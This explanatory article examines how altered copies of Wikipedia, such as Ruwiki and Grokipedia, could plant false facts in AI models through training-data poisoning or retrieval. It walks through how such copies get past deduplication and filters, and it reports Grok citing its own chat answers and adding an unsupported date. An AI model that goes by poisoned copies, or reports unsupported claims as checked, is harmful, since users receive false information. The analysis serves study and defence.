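# Altered copies of trusted reference works as a way to manipulate AI models

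## Mirrors, forks and how AI models read them

Thousands of websites carry copies of Wikipedia, the best-known online reference work. Most repeat the original word for word, some have drifted away from it, and a few change particular facts but leave the surrounding text the same. Developers train AI language models on these copies, and the models also retrieve them when looking something up to answer a question. The worry is that someone could use a slightly changed copy to put a false fact into a model's answers.

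An altered copy can differ from the original by a single number. In an invented example, an encyclopedia has a 600-word article on a dam, which gives the river, the year of completion, the height of the wall and, once, the maximum safe water level of 84 metres. Someone copies the article to another site and changes only the 84, to 94. A reader who checked the river or the year against another book would find them correct, and might well trust the water level more as a result.

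### Why there are so many copies

Wikipedia's founders and editors chose terms that invite copying. Its Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, lets anyone republish or change the text, for profit or not, as long as they credit the source and release their version on the same terms. Wikipedia first used the GNU Free Documentation License, moved to version 3.0 of the Creative Commons licence in 2009 and adopted version 4.0 in June 2023, according to Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023). On its *License information* page for people who download its data, the Wikimedia Foundation allows use "for any purpose (including commercial purposes!)".

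The licence allows changed copies as well as exact ones, so contributors have what programmers call the right to fork. If they dislike how a project is going, they can take the whole text and continue it elsewhere under their own rules. Contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia did this in 2002, when they thought advertising was coming, and founded Enciclopedia Libre. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger began Citizendium as a fork of the English edition in 2006 and gave up the fork a year later. Wikipedia's *FAQ/Forking* says that anyone may fork the encyclopedia or a single article, and that a direct link back to the article is sufficient credit. It also directs readers to the dumps, which are downloadable snapshots of a whole wiki at one date and exist partly to make forking easy.

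Most sites that have copied Wikipedia did so to make money from advertising. Wikipedia runs no advertisements and relies on donations, according to a Pew Research Center profile for the encyclopedia's 25th anniversary, but a site that copies its articles can put advertisements beside them and pay nothing for the writing. *Precise Detection of Content Reuse in the Web* (Ardi and Heidemann, 2019) searched for paragraphs from a June 2008 copy of the English Wikipedia in November 2009 to April 2010 data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. More than 100,000 sites contained some of the text. Of the 40 sites that contained the most, 31 were wholesale copies by outsiders, nearly all of them commercial. Thirteen of those copies formed a ring in which each site linked to another and carried an advertisement on every page.

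In *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise with software that could also detect reworded passages. In a tenth of Common Crawl, some 591 million pages, they found 4,898 websites with at least one page that reused a Wikipedia article. All but a few of the sites showed advertisements, and the reused text made up more than 90% of the main content on nearly all the pages. They estimated that these sites earned at least $45,000 a month from advertising, and that all such sites on the web earned $5.5 million a month. The larger figure is very rough because it assumes one advertisement per page, a tenth of Wikipedia's traffic and 600,000 copying sites worldwide.

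Wikipedia's editors also keep a list of mirrors and forks by hand, in alphabetical parts, with an archive, *Mirrors and forks/Archive*, for defunct sites. One entry covers 0po0.com, which credited Wikipedia but showed no obvious licence notice or link to the original. An editor marked it as defunct in February 2015. Another covers 1-bike.com, which named the licence and linked back, but by September 2007 its address led only to a placeholder. The list shows how varied and short-lived copies can be, but the two crawl studies are a better guide to the scale of copying. Both studies predate chatbots, so they measure copying aimed at search engines and their users.

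### Mirrors, forks, stale copies and altered copies

A mirror is a site that republishes a reference work unchanged. Mirrors spread the load on busy servers, serve as backups and keep a text available when the original can't be reached. When Turkish authorities blocked Wikipedia in 2017, people set up several mirrors so that readers there could still read it, as Geybullayeva (2017) reported in *In Turkey, Mirror Websites Are Helping Users Reconnect to Wikipedia*.

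A fork starts as a copy, which its own editors or software then change. Ruwiki, which began in 2023 as a copy of the Russian Wikipedia, relies on human editors, while Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, relies on a language model. A fork may leave many articles unchanged, so the same site can mirror the original on some pages and differ greatly from it on others.

To judge a copy, one compares it with the canonical source, which is the publisher's own version of the text. A wiki's canonical source keeps changing, because every time an editor saves a page, the software stores a new revision with its own number and date. A site that copied the dam article in March and hasn't changed it since may differ from the original by December. If the dam's engineers had raised the limit from 82 to 84 metres in June, the site would still show 82. This is a stale copy. Its figure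 is out of date but exactly matches an earlier revision that anyone can look up.

The copy with 94 metres is different because no revision of the original ever had that number. It is an altered copy, meaning a near-duplicate of a reference text in which some facts have changed. The definition leaves out motive because the text alone rarely reveals it. A forger could have typed 94, but so could a careless copyist, or an editor who had good reason to think 84 was wrong. Near-identical passages can also come to differ without anyone intending it. Alshomary and colleagues compared Wikipedia with itself and found two articles with almost the same account of how children's teeth appear. In one, the first teeth arrive at around six months, and in the other at eight. Probably someone copied the passage from one article to the other, and later editors changed only one of them.

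Most copies are harmless, and the licence permits copying, but it is less clear whether most are strictly lawful. Alshomary and colleagues found that 94% of the copying pages outside Wikipedia never mentioned Wikipedia, which breaches the requirement to give credit. The missing credit may matter little to a human reader, but it leaves a program that collects text in bulk with no pointer to the original, and so no easy way to notice that the two disagree.

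### Two routes into a model

Text from the web reaches a language model either during training or at the moment it answers.

Developers train a model by running it through an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusting it to get better at predicting what comes next. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl. FineWeb, a widely used English collection, draws on crawls from mid-2013 to mid-2025 and holds more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) after filtering, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Wikipedia text enters training data in two ways. Some dataset builders download it directly from Wikipedia. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) calls Wikipedia a staple of training data and describes a collection of openly licensed text that used the official dumps from March 2025, keeping only the latest revision of each page. The same project downloaded approximately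 330,000 wikis, too many to check by hand. Wikipedia text also comes in through web crawls, which include whatever copies the crawler happened to visit.

After training, the model does not go back to the page. The dam article leaves only a tendency, strong or weak, to continue a sentence about the dam's water level with 84 or with 94. Usually no record ties that tendency to any one document.

Data poisoning means placing material where a model will learn from it, in order to change how the model behaves. Unlike the definition of an altered copy, this definition depends on purpose. Posting the 94-metre article so that future models will learn the number is data poisoning, but a typing error with the same effect is not.

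The other route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents fetched when the question is asked. Suppose a user asks for the dam's maximum safe water level. Software turns the question into a search and adds a few pages or passages from the results to the model's input, along with the question. The model then writes an answer from that input, often with links. If the input includes the altered passage, the model can use the figure 94 even if the page was not in its training data.

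With retrieval, a page can affect a model's answers on the day it enters the search index, and the effect normally stops when the page drops out. Training takes far longer to pick up a change, because a developer must first collect the page and train a model on it, but the effect can then outlast the page by years. Retrieval also leaves more evidence to inspect, because the software can record which page supplied the number.

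On either route, the reader may never see the original. Claessens (2026) reported in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that AI systems draw heavily on Wikipedia without always sending readers back to it. Someone who gets the water level from a chatbot and looks no further won't come across the 84.

### A chain of four claims

At least four things have to happen for an altered copy to corrupt an AI model's answers, and each can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A crawler or search engine has to collect the copy. The copy has to survive filtering. The model has to treat 94 rather than 84 as the dam's figure. Finally, this has to change an answer that somebody receives.

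The claim about collection has the most evidence, at least for copies in general. Both crawl studies found many Wikipedia copies in Common Crawl. A particular page may still be missed, since a crawl covers only part of the web and can easily overlook a new site with few links pointing to it.

It is less clear whether filtering would remove an altered copy. Builders of training data throw out text that looks like junk, and they also deduplicate, which means removing repeated or nearly repeated documents. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a typical procedure. It treats two documents as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is above 0.8, meaning that more than four-fifths of all the short runs of words found in either document appear in both. Two 600-word articles that differ in one number would score well above that, so the procedure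 should flag them if both are in the collection. But the score does not show which article is right, and a builder who keeps only one may keep the wrong one. Some collections are also not deduplicated this way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of mixed training collections in which more than half of the documents had at least one duplicate.

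There is also some evidence that ordinary quality filters do little to screen texts by publisher. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes a dataset of 118 million articles from state media outlets, taken from FineWeb and its multilingual sister collection after filtering and deduplication. These are news articles rather than copies of an encyclopedia, so the comparison is limited. Still, if so many well-formed articles from state outlets pass the filters, the filters are unlikely to reject a well-formed article about a dam for poor quality.

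A model may read the altered copy without believing it if it has conflicting information. It may have seen 84 in the original and in dozens of mirrors during training, or the search may return the original alongside the altered copy. Experiments are needed to find out how a model handles such a conflict, since it can't be inferred from the copy's presence in a training set.

The altered copy can change an answer only if somebody asks about the water level, and even then a model that has learned the figure of 94 may hedge or give both figures. To prove that the copy changed an answer, an experimenter also has to know what the model would have said without it. A chatbot that gives 94 may have taken the figure from the altered copy, or it may simply have got the number wrong.

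An altered copy changes an answer only if all four claims hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each held half the time, given that the earlier ones held, one altered copy in sixteen would change an answer. The real proportions are surely different and vary with the subject. Facts about an obscure dam with a single article behind them are more exposed than the height of Mount Everest. Posting many copies also raises the chance that at least one of them changes an answer.

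### Vandalism and invented sites

The nearest alternative to planting a false fact in an altered copy is to vandalise the original. A vandal who changes 84 to 94 on Wikipedia creates a new revision, which records the date and the editor's account or address, and any other editor can undo it. How quickly that happens depends on the article. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, wrote in Techdirt in July 2026 that many of the most popular articles are informative and comprehensive, but second-tier articles do not consistently get the same attention. An article about a little-known dam probably ranks lower still. Vandalism that lasts is very useful to the attacker, because the false number is then in the canonical source and spreads to every mirror that updates from it. It can also enter the dumps if the edit is still in place when the Foundation makes one.

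The person who makes an altered copy controls the site that hosts it, so Wikipedia's editors cannot revert the changes, and they can stay up for as long as someone pays for the hosting. But the copy lacks Wikipedia's address and reputation, and the forger has to hope that crawlers, search engines and models will give the page weight without them.

A manipulator could also invent a whole site. *Internetas valgo pats save* (2026), from the Lithuanian news outlet 15min, described a site called Halupedia that presents AI hallucinations, which are plausible statements with no basis in fact, as encyclopedia knowledge. Halupedia does this ironically, but others could do it in earnest. A reader may expose a wholly invented article by checking almost any detail, but has no original to compare it with. The altered dam article is harder to catch by checking details, because 599 words of true text surround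 the false number, but anyone who compares it with the original will find that this number is the only difference.

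## Ruwiki and other forks edited by people

In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) compared 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia articles with their copies in Ruwiki. They believed theirs was the first study of a fork rewritten to meet a country's regulations.

### A fork made to follow Russian law

Vladimir Medeyko announced Ruwiki in May 2023, while he was the director of Wikimedia RU, the non-profit that supported Russian Wikipedia. A test version opened that June and the full site in January 2024. He took the name from Russian Wikipedia's editors, who had long used "ruwiki" as a nickname for their site.

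"Ruwiki is a Russian organisation, and Russia has its own laws," Medeyko told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). Since March 2022, those laws have made it a crime to spread what the authorities consider false information about the army. According to the same outlet, Ruwiki's editors regularly remove criticism of the government, reports of torture in prisons and references to "foreign agents", a label the state gives to people and organisations it distrusts.

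Before the launch, he also promised more neutral and up-to-date articles, help from AI, and paid editors free of Wikipedia's internal quarrels, according to *Russian Wiki-fork flails, failing readers and editors* (Victoria, 2025), an opinion piece in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Investors have put an estimated 2 billion roubles (about $22 million) into the project.

### Separating the fork's edits from Wikipedia's

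Wikipedia's editors have kept working on the original articles since Ruwiki copied them, so simply comparing the two live sites would not separate the articles Ruwiki altered from those that are only out of date. Trokhymovych and colleagues avoided this problem by using the revision numbers.

The researchers took 1,925,452 page titles from the June 2023 dump of Russian Wikipedia and collected the matching Ruwiki pages, with records running from May to September 2023. Both sites run on the MediaWiki software, which stores each revision's number along with the previous revision's number. Pages that Ruwiki had copied kept their Wikipedia numbers. The researchers took the latest Ruwiki revision of each page and looked for its pair of numbers in the history of the same page on Russian Wikipedia. If they found the pair, the Ruwiki page was an exact copy of some version of the Wikipedia page, and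 they counted it as a duplicate even if the Wikipedia page had changed since.

If the pair was missing, someone at Ruwiki had edited the page. The researchers then went back through the page's Ruwiki history to the last revision that Wikipedia also had, and compared it with Ruwiki's current text. A dam article with the outdated figure of 82 metres would count as a duplicate, while one with the figure of 94 metres would count as edited by the fork.

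Software then listed the sentences that Ruwiki's editors had inserted or deleted. If an inserted sentence and a deleted one had a similarity above 0.6, measured by single-character changes, the software treated them as one changed sentence. It also recorded changes to references, images and categories (labels that group articles by subject).

One of Ruwiki's edits closely resembles the invented dam. Russian Wikipedia's article on Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta, put it in the Kherson region of Ukraine. Ruwiki's editors kept the sentence but changed the location to the "Kherson region of Russia".

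### Few pages, but well-read ones

Exact duplicates made up 97.33% of the pages. Another 0.92% had been deleted from Ruwiki or had restricted access. Ruwiki's editors had changed the remaining 1.75%, or 33,664 pages. They had changed the text of about 18,500 pages (0.96%) and only things like formatting, references or tags on the other 0.79%. Victoria repeats a newspaper's claim that "all articles were edited", which was false, at least in 2023.

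The changed pages were much more popular than the rest. They drew 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, with 9.6% going to pages whose text had changed. They were also more contentious. Wikipedia's editors had undone edits they judged damaging at almost twice the rate on these pages as on duplicated ones.

These are views of the original articles on Wikipedia, so they don't show what people read on Ruwiki. A little evidence on that comes from bizon.ru, which published what reads like a press release listing the fork's most-read articles in the first quarter of 2025: "Russia", "Military actions in Ukraine (since 2022)" and "Greenland". At least one of the three is on the subject that Ruwiki's editors worked on hardest.

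That focus is clearest in the countries the articles concern. The researchers used a tool to predict these countries, and it found at least one for 53.7% of the pages. Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5% of the pages tagged to both Ukraine and Russia, more than forty times the rate for the whole encyclopedia. Pages about Ukraine alone and about Belarus were also more common among the changed pages than elsewhere. The researchers do not explain why pages about the United States were unusually common among the missing ones.

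### Why a random sample would miss the changes

Suppose a developer checks 100 random Ruwiki pages to see whether Ruwiki is close enough to Russian Wikipedia to use in its place. Based on the 2023 figures, the developer should expect to find about one page with changed text and has a 38% chance of finding none. Any change found might be harmless, such as the one in the article on the television quiz *Svoya igra*, where Ruwiki's editors changed the broadcast time from Sundays to weekends. The developer could reasonably conclude that Ruwiki is a mirror of Russian Wikipedia with a few corrections.

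If the developer instead chose 100 pages in proportion to how often people read them on Wikipedia, about ten would have changed text. If the developer took 100 pages tagged to both Ukraine and Russia, about 78 would have changes of some kind. All three samples would describe the same site accurately, but someone who planned to use it for questions about the war would learn of the risk only from the last.

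Journalists who compared individual articles found the same pattern. Meduza's *Grokipedia vs. Ruwiki* (2025) cites a 2024 report by the outlet T-invariant that most of Ruwiki's apolitical articles are word-for-word copies. Ruwiki's article on transgender people is also largely a copy, but some sentences appear to be missing, including one saying that transgender identity is not a disease or disorder. But the article on the war in Ukraine opens by defining the war as "an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the United States and NATO", and follows the Russian government's account throughout.

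Ruwiki's article on the war is probably easier to catch than its one-word change about the bay in Kherson. The war article differs so much from the original that a reader who knows the subject will notice at once, and software probably wouldn't flag the two texts as near-duplicates. The one-word change is closer to the kind of alteration that worries people who build AI systems.

### What the editors changed

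Trokhymovych and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to help sort the edits by subject. They took the 30,599 changed pages with the most common types of edit and had the model summarise each page's changes in at most 40 words. They then converted each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and used a standard clustering program to sort the summaries into eight groups by similarity. Finally, they gave the model 20 summaries from each group and had it write a name and description for the group.

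The researchers had the model check each summary from the first attempt against its group's description, and 78.1% fitted. In the group that the model had named "LGBT Rights and History", only 1.6% did, because most of the edits in it were unrelated. The researchers then had the model reassign the summaries that didn't fit, with "other changes" as an extra option, which raised the overall fit to 92%. The final groups were as follows.

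| What the edits did | Share |
|---|---|
| Moved places from Ukraine to Russia or to the Russian-backed "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk | 24.2% |
| Updated templates, references and geographical labels | 18.2% |
| Updated labels on cultural topics, including age limits | 11.8% |
| Replaced words such as "invasion" and "war" | 11.2% |
| Removed a category that warned editors to take care | 10.4% |
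| Cut or reworded the reasons for sanctions | 8.2% |
| Added tags about Russian law on medicines | 5.3% |
| Changed text on LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other changes | 10.2% |

The groups on territory, war terminology and sanctions make up about 44% of the edits. About 46% fall into the four groups that mainly concern labels, templates and tags. The researchers call their subject "knowledge manipulation", but many of these edits, such as a tag on a drug article, do not make any statement false. Some may still matter more than they seem to. For example, Ruwiki's editors took about 5,000 pages out of the warning category, which had marked articles that needed careful editing.

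Some of the sanctions edits are misleading even though the remaining text is true. The original article on Vladimir Samokish explained that he was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's version says only that he is on the sanctions lists of the European Union, the United States, Britain and other countries. A fact-checker would find no error in the new sentence, because the edit only removed the reason for the sanctions.

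Ruwiki's editors also changed the references. They most often added links to websites of the Russian government and the administrations of occupied territories, and most often deleted links to Ukrainian government sites. A reader who doubts a changed statement and follows the footnote may therefore find a source that supports it. In the text, the editors often replaced "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian name for the region, with "Donetsk People's Republic", and they removed mentions of Ukraine's parliament from 2,358 pages.

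The timing of the edits suggests that much of this work was paid. In August 2023, 53% of human edits on Ruwiki fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC (11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow), compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. Weekend activity on Ruwiki was very low. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that the difference may instead arise because Wikipedia's Russian-speaking editors are spread over more time zones. But Medeyko had promised to pay Ruwiki's editors, so one would expect them to work office hours.

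The counts of changed pages come from matching revision numbers, so they are more trustworthy than the shares in the table, which depend on a language model's judgement. The same model wrote the summaries, named the groups and judged how well they fitted, so the 92% mostly measures how consistent the model was. A human reader might have chosen different groups.

All the numbers are also from 2023, when the fork was a few months old. The study started from Wikipedia's titles, so it left out pages that Ruwiki's editors had created from scratch. The researchers expected few such pages, which was reasonable at the time. But according to bizon.ru, Ruwiki gained 29,429 articles in the first three months of 2025, almost as many as its editors had changed in total by September 2023. New articles have no revision in common with Wikipedia, so a repeat of the study would need a different method for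 them.

### What became of the plan to train models on Ruwiki

In an interview with the Russian news site Lenta.ru in June 2023, Medeyko announced a plan to use Ruwiki's data to train language models. Trokhymovych and colleagues gave this plan as one reason for studying the fork. Since then, Ruwiki's developers have described retrieval rather than training.

In October 2024 Ruwiki's developers added YandexGPT, a language model from the Russian technology company Yandex, to the site's search function. According to Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025), the developers say the model writes answers from Ruwiki's existing articles and links to the ones it used. A system can work this way without being trained on the articles, though some accounts describe it as a model trained on Ruwiki. By October 2025 the home page had become a text box for questions, much like a chatbot's.

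The arrangement was still in place in late 2026. In an August interview with the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ, *«Вопрос достоверности данных становится критическим»* (2026), Medeyko discussed the use of AI, the work with Yandex and an audience that had grown to 13 million users. In December, Scott wrote in *Who Gets Credit for the Knowledge in AI Responses* (2026) that the assistant's answers rest entirely on the encyclopedia's own articles. Scott's article is promotional and presents this as a guarantee of accuracy, but it makes answers about the war less accurate, because the assistant has no other source to check the changed pages against.

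When Meduza's journalists tried the assistant in 2025, with Ruwiki's articles to draw on, it answered vaguely about what Putin could be criticised or praised for. YandexGPT had refused to discuss this a year earlier. The assistant also recommended VPN services and explained how to get around website blocks, apparently because Ruwiki's editors had not yet removed that material from Ruwiki's more than two million articles. These results suggest that Ruwiki's text affected the answers, but this was not a controlled test. Yandex may have changed the model during the year, and the journalists did not ask the same model the same questions without Ruwiki's text.

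Yandex or another company could still train models on the articles without announcing it, and web crawlers can collect them like any other public pages. The Russian presidential administration is also building a national corpus meant to train both Russian and Western models, guided by the country's "cultural code", according to ПРАЙМ's *В России появится база данных для обучения нейросетей* (2026). Ruwiki would be an obvious source to include, but that is a guess.

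### Qiuwen Baike, Runiversalis and Hamichlol

Like Ruwiki, Qiuwen Baike dates from 2023 and has editors who adapt Wikipedia to outside rules. It is a fork of the Chinese Wikipedia that aims to comply with the Chinese government's policies, and it is the closest parallel to Ruwiki in purpose.

Runiversalis, an earlier Russian project, dates from 2022. Its content must follow Russian law and what its founders call traditional values. *Pro-Kremlin Wikipedia alternative off to a rough start* (2022), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies disinformation, describes member-only pages, restrictive content rules and little transparency. It concludes that Runiversalis is a wiki only in its name and software.

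Hamichlol serves Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews, and its editors censor it to suit that community. They do this for religious reasons, with no government behind the fork, and many readers may want the censorship. A developer who collects the text for a general-purpose model still has the same problem as with a government-backed fork, because the pages reflect the community's choices and may look like ordinary encyclopedia articles.

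Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that others could apply their method to Runiversalis and Hamichlol. Ruwiki's figures can't predict the results, because a fork with fewer editors might leave even more pages unchanged, and one with stricter rules might change far more than 1.75%.

### An early test with Baidu Baike

The Ruwiki study measured changes in text but did not test how learning from the changed text affects a model. Yang and Roberts had tested something close to this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), using the Chinese Wikipedia, which the Chinese government blocks, and Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that the Chinese search company Baidu runs in line with the government's requirements.

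Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. A word embedding is a simple language model that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can then measure whether a word such as "democracy" is closer to favourable or unfavourable adjectives. According to Trokhymovych and colleagues' summary of the result, the associations between adjectives and political concepts differed significantly depending on which encyclopedia the embeddings were trained on.

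This is good evidence that a model can pick up the slant of a censored reference work. It is weaker evidence about altered copies, because Baidu Baike is not a fork of Wikipedia. The two have different authors, articles and styles, any of which could have contributed to the difference. Word embeddings are also much simpler than today's chatbots, which learn from far more than one encyclopedia.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with Ruwiki by training one model on its pages and another on the last revisions it shared with Russian Wikipedia. More than 97% of the text would be identical, so any consistent difference in the models' answers, for example about which country Kherson belongs to, would have to come from Ruwiki's edits.

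## Grokipedia, a fork rewritten by a language model

Ruwiki's editors changed fewer than 2% of the pages they copied. xAI made Grokipedia by having its language model, Grok, rewrite a much larger share of the material taken from Wikipedia. This gives researchers plenty of changed text to study but makes it harder to tell which facts changed.

### How xAI made Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles in English. Musk had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias and nicknamed it "Wokepedia". The company's stated aim, as Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) quote it in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, was to "purge out the propaganda" and provide "truthful" entries.

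Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from Musk. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), he said on a podcast on 31 October that he had asked xAI to have Grok go through the top million Wikipedia articles, research their subjects on the rest of the public internet, fix mistakes and add context. Articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok". By mid-January 2026 the site had more than six million articles, so most must have been added after the launch.

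xAI has disclosed little about the instructions it gave Grok or the sources Grok used. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Polarizing knowledge?* describes Grokipedia as a fork of Wikipedia that Grok alters automatically, which fits the launch version well. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them.

### How much of the text came from Wikipedia

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) was the first full comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Between 28 and 30 October, Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, or 99.8% of the site, and matched them by title with that week's English Wikipedia. Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles drew 69% of English Wikipedia's page views that month. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data,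 but did this study independently.

A footer on 56% of the articles stated that xAI had adapted the content from Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence. The researchers suspect that xAI gave Grok different instructions for articles with and without the footer.

Grokipedia doesn't run on Wikipedia's software, so Triedman and Mantzarlis couldn't match revision numbers the way the Ruwiki researchers had. Instead, they cut each article into overlapping 250-token chunks, used a small Google model to compute an embedding (a list of numbers) for each chunk, and measured how similar the two versions' chunks were.

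The measure was cosine similarity, which treats the two lists of numbers as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them. For lists *a* and *b*, it is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

Articles with the footer had a mean similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for those without it. Similarity was highest in the introductions and fell steadily further down the page, so comparing only the opening paragraphs would overestimate how similar the two encyclopedias are. Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) also found a decline from section to section in *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, particularly on controversial topics.

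Articles without a footer could still contain text copied from Wikipedia. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no footer, but its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", which two people writing independently would be unlikely to make. Grokipedia cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, about once in every 100,000 citations.

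### What a similarity score can miss

Changing the dam's maximum water level from 84 to 94 metres would barely change the passage's embedding, because the passage would still be about the same dam and use almost the same words. The similarity would stay close to 1. The score would probably fall further if the sentence were rewritten in a completely different style but kept the correct figure of 84.

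A mean of 0.90 is therefore good evidence that Grokipedia's text derives from Wikipedia's, but it does not show how many facts Grok changed. Averaging over a whole article also hides small changes, because one altered chunk among thirty has little effect on the mean. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their method can miss a one-word change that affects how an event reads.

The fact-checking site PolitiFact found a change of this size in the article on the Canadian singer Feist. Grok had copied the text from Wikipedia and added that her father died in May 2021. That date could be right, but the source cited for it is a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which could not have reported a death four years later.

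A diff would reveal an added line like this in an otherwise identical article. It is far less useful where Grok reworded nearly every sentence, because an important change is hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones. Articles with the footer also had a public log of Grok's edits to the Wikipedia text. Triedman and Mantzarlis could not collect those logs on their first attempt, but the logs would be a better guide to changed facts than any similarity score.

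### Which articles Grok rewrote

In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) studied which Wikipedia pages xAI included in Grokipedia and which of those Grok rewrote. Popularity mattered most for inclusion. With other features held constant, a page in the lowest of four popularity bands had a 0.5% chance of being included, compared with 83% for a page in the highest. Among the included pages, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references and those whose editors had recently undone each other's edits.

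The researchers counted a page as unchanged if it had the Wikipedia footer and as rewritten if it did not. About 93% of the articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics lacked the footer, compared with 44% of all articles. The articles that Wikipedia's editors rate most highly were also more likely to lack it, while short, basic ones usually had it. The footer is a rough test, because Grok had edited some pages that had it and copied parts of others that did not. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the text with Wikipedia's and found that controversial articles differed more, with a mean similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the rest.

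Mohammadi and Yasseri compared 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia versions. They combined eight measures of wording, meaning and style into one score, and the pairs fell into two distinct groups, with 34% very similar and 66% substantially different. In the second group, the Grokipedia articles averaged 8,983 words, against 6,915 on Wikipedia, and were much harder to read. Across all the pairs, Grokipedia had 20 references per thousand words and Wikipedia had 35.

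Even where Grok changed the wording, it often kept the same narrative. Hadad and colleagues used software to extract who did what to whom from 395 popular articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. More than three-quarters of the people and organisations that featured prominently had about the same mix of friendly and hostile relations in both encyclopedias.

At launch, some Grokipedia pages were almost identical to Wikipedia's and others were altered copies, but many had changed so much that they were no longer near-duplicates of any Wikipedia page.

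### Different sources

At launch, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both sites' citations against a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate often-disputed sources. Sources rated "generally reliable", however, made up only 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 12.7% of Wikipedia's. At least one blacklisted site appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

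Judging a rival by Wikipedia's own list is a little unfair, but ratings compiled by outside experts showed the same drop in quality. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

Some of Grok's sources were its own earlier answers. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to Grok conversations that users had made public. One supported a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. In that conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok called some of what it found "speculative".

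Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, classified nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 heavily revised article pairs. They found that a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations were to academic or journalistic sources, and a larger share were to user-generated content, campaign groups and think tanks. Both results could be right, because Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work rather than the website hosting it, and they collected their articles in September 2026, almost a year after Grokipedia's launch.

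### Testing the facts

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked Grokipedia's statements directly. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. They compared these articles, also called LLMpedia, with Grokipedia pages they downloaded in February 2026, covering 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects.

Another small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, picked out up to ten factual claims from each article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. It labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. A claim counted as refuted only if it contradicted something in the evidence, such as a founding date. If the evidence did not mention the matter, the claim was labeled as lacking enough evidence. The researchers then repeated the test with pages from a vetted list of 133 other websites.

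| Measure | Grokipedia | LLMpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Wikipedia's wording (0 to 1) | 0.493 | 0.256 |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| Claims refuted by Wikipedia | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Claims lacking evidence in Wikipedia | 19.1% | 13.3% |
| Claims refuted by the other websites | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The similarity measure in the table compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight, so 0.493 is not comparable with the embedding scores of 0.77 and 0.90. Grokipedia's wording scored nearly twice as high as LLMpedia's for similarity to Wikipedia, but its rate of refuted claims was more than twice as high. A text can evidently be closer to a trusted source's wording than another text is and still be less accurate.

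The exact rates are uncertain. A human reviewer checked 33 claims that the judge had marked as refuted by Wikipedia and agreed with 27 of the verdicts. All 33 came from LLMpedia, so nobody measured the judge's accuracy on Grokipedia's longer, denser prose. But Grokipedia did worse by a similar margin against both sets of evidence, so the difference probably doesn't come only from treating Wikipedia as correct.

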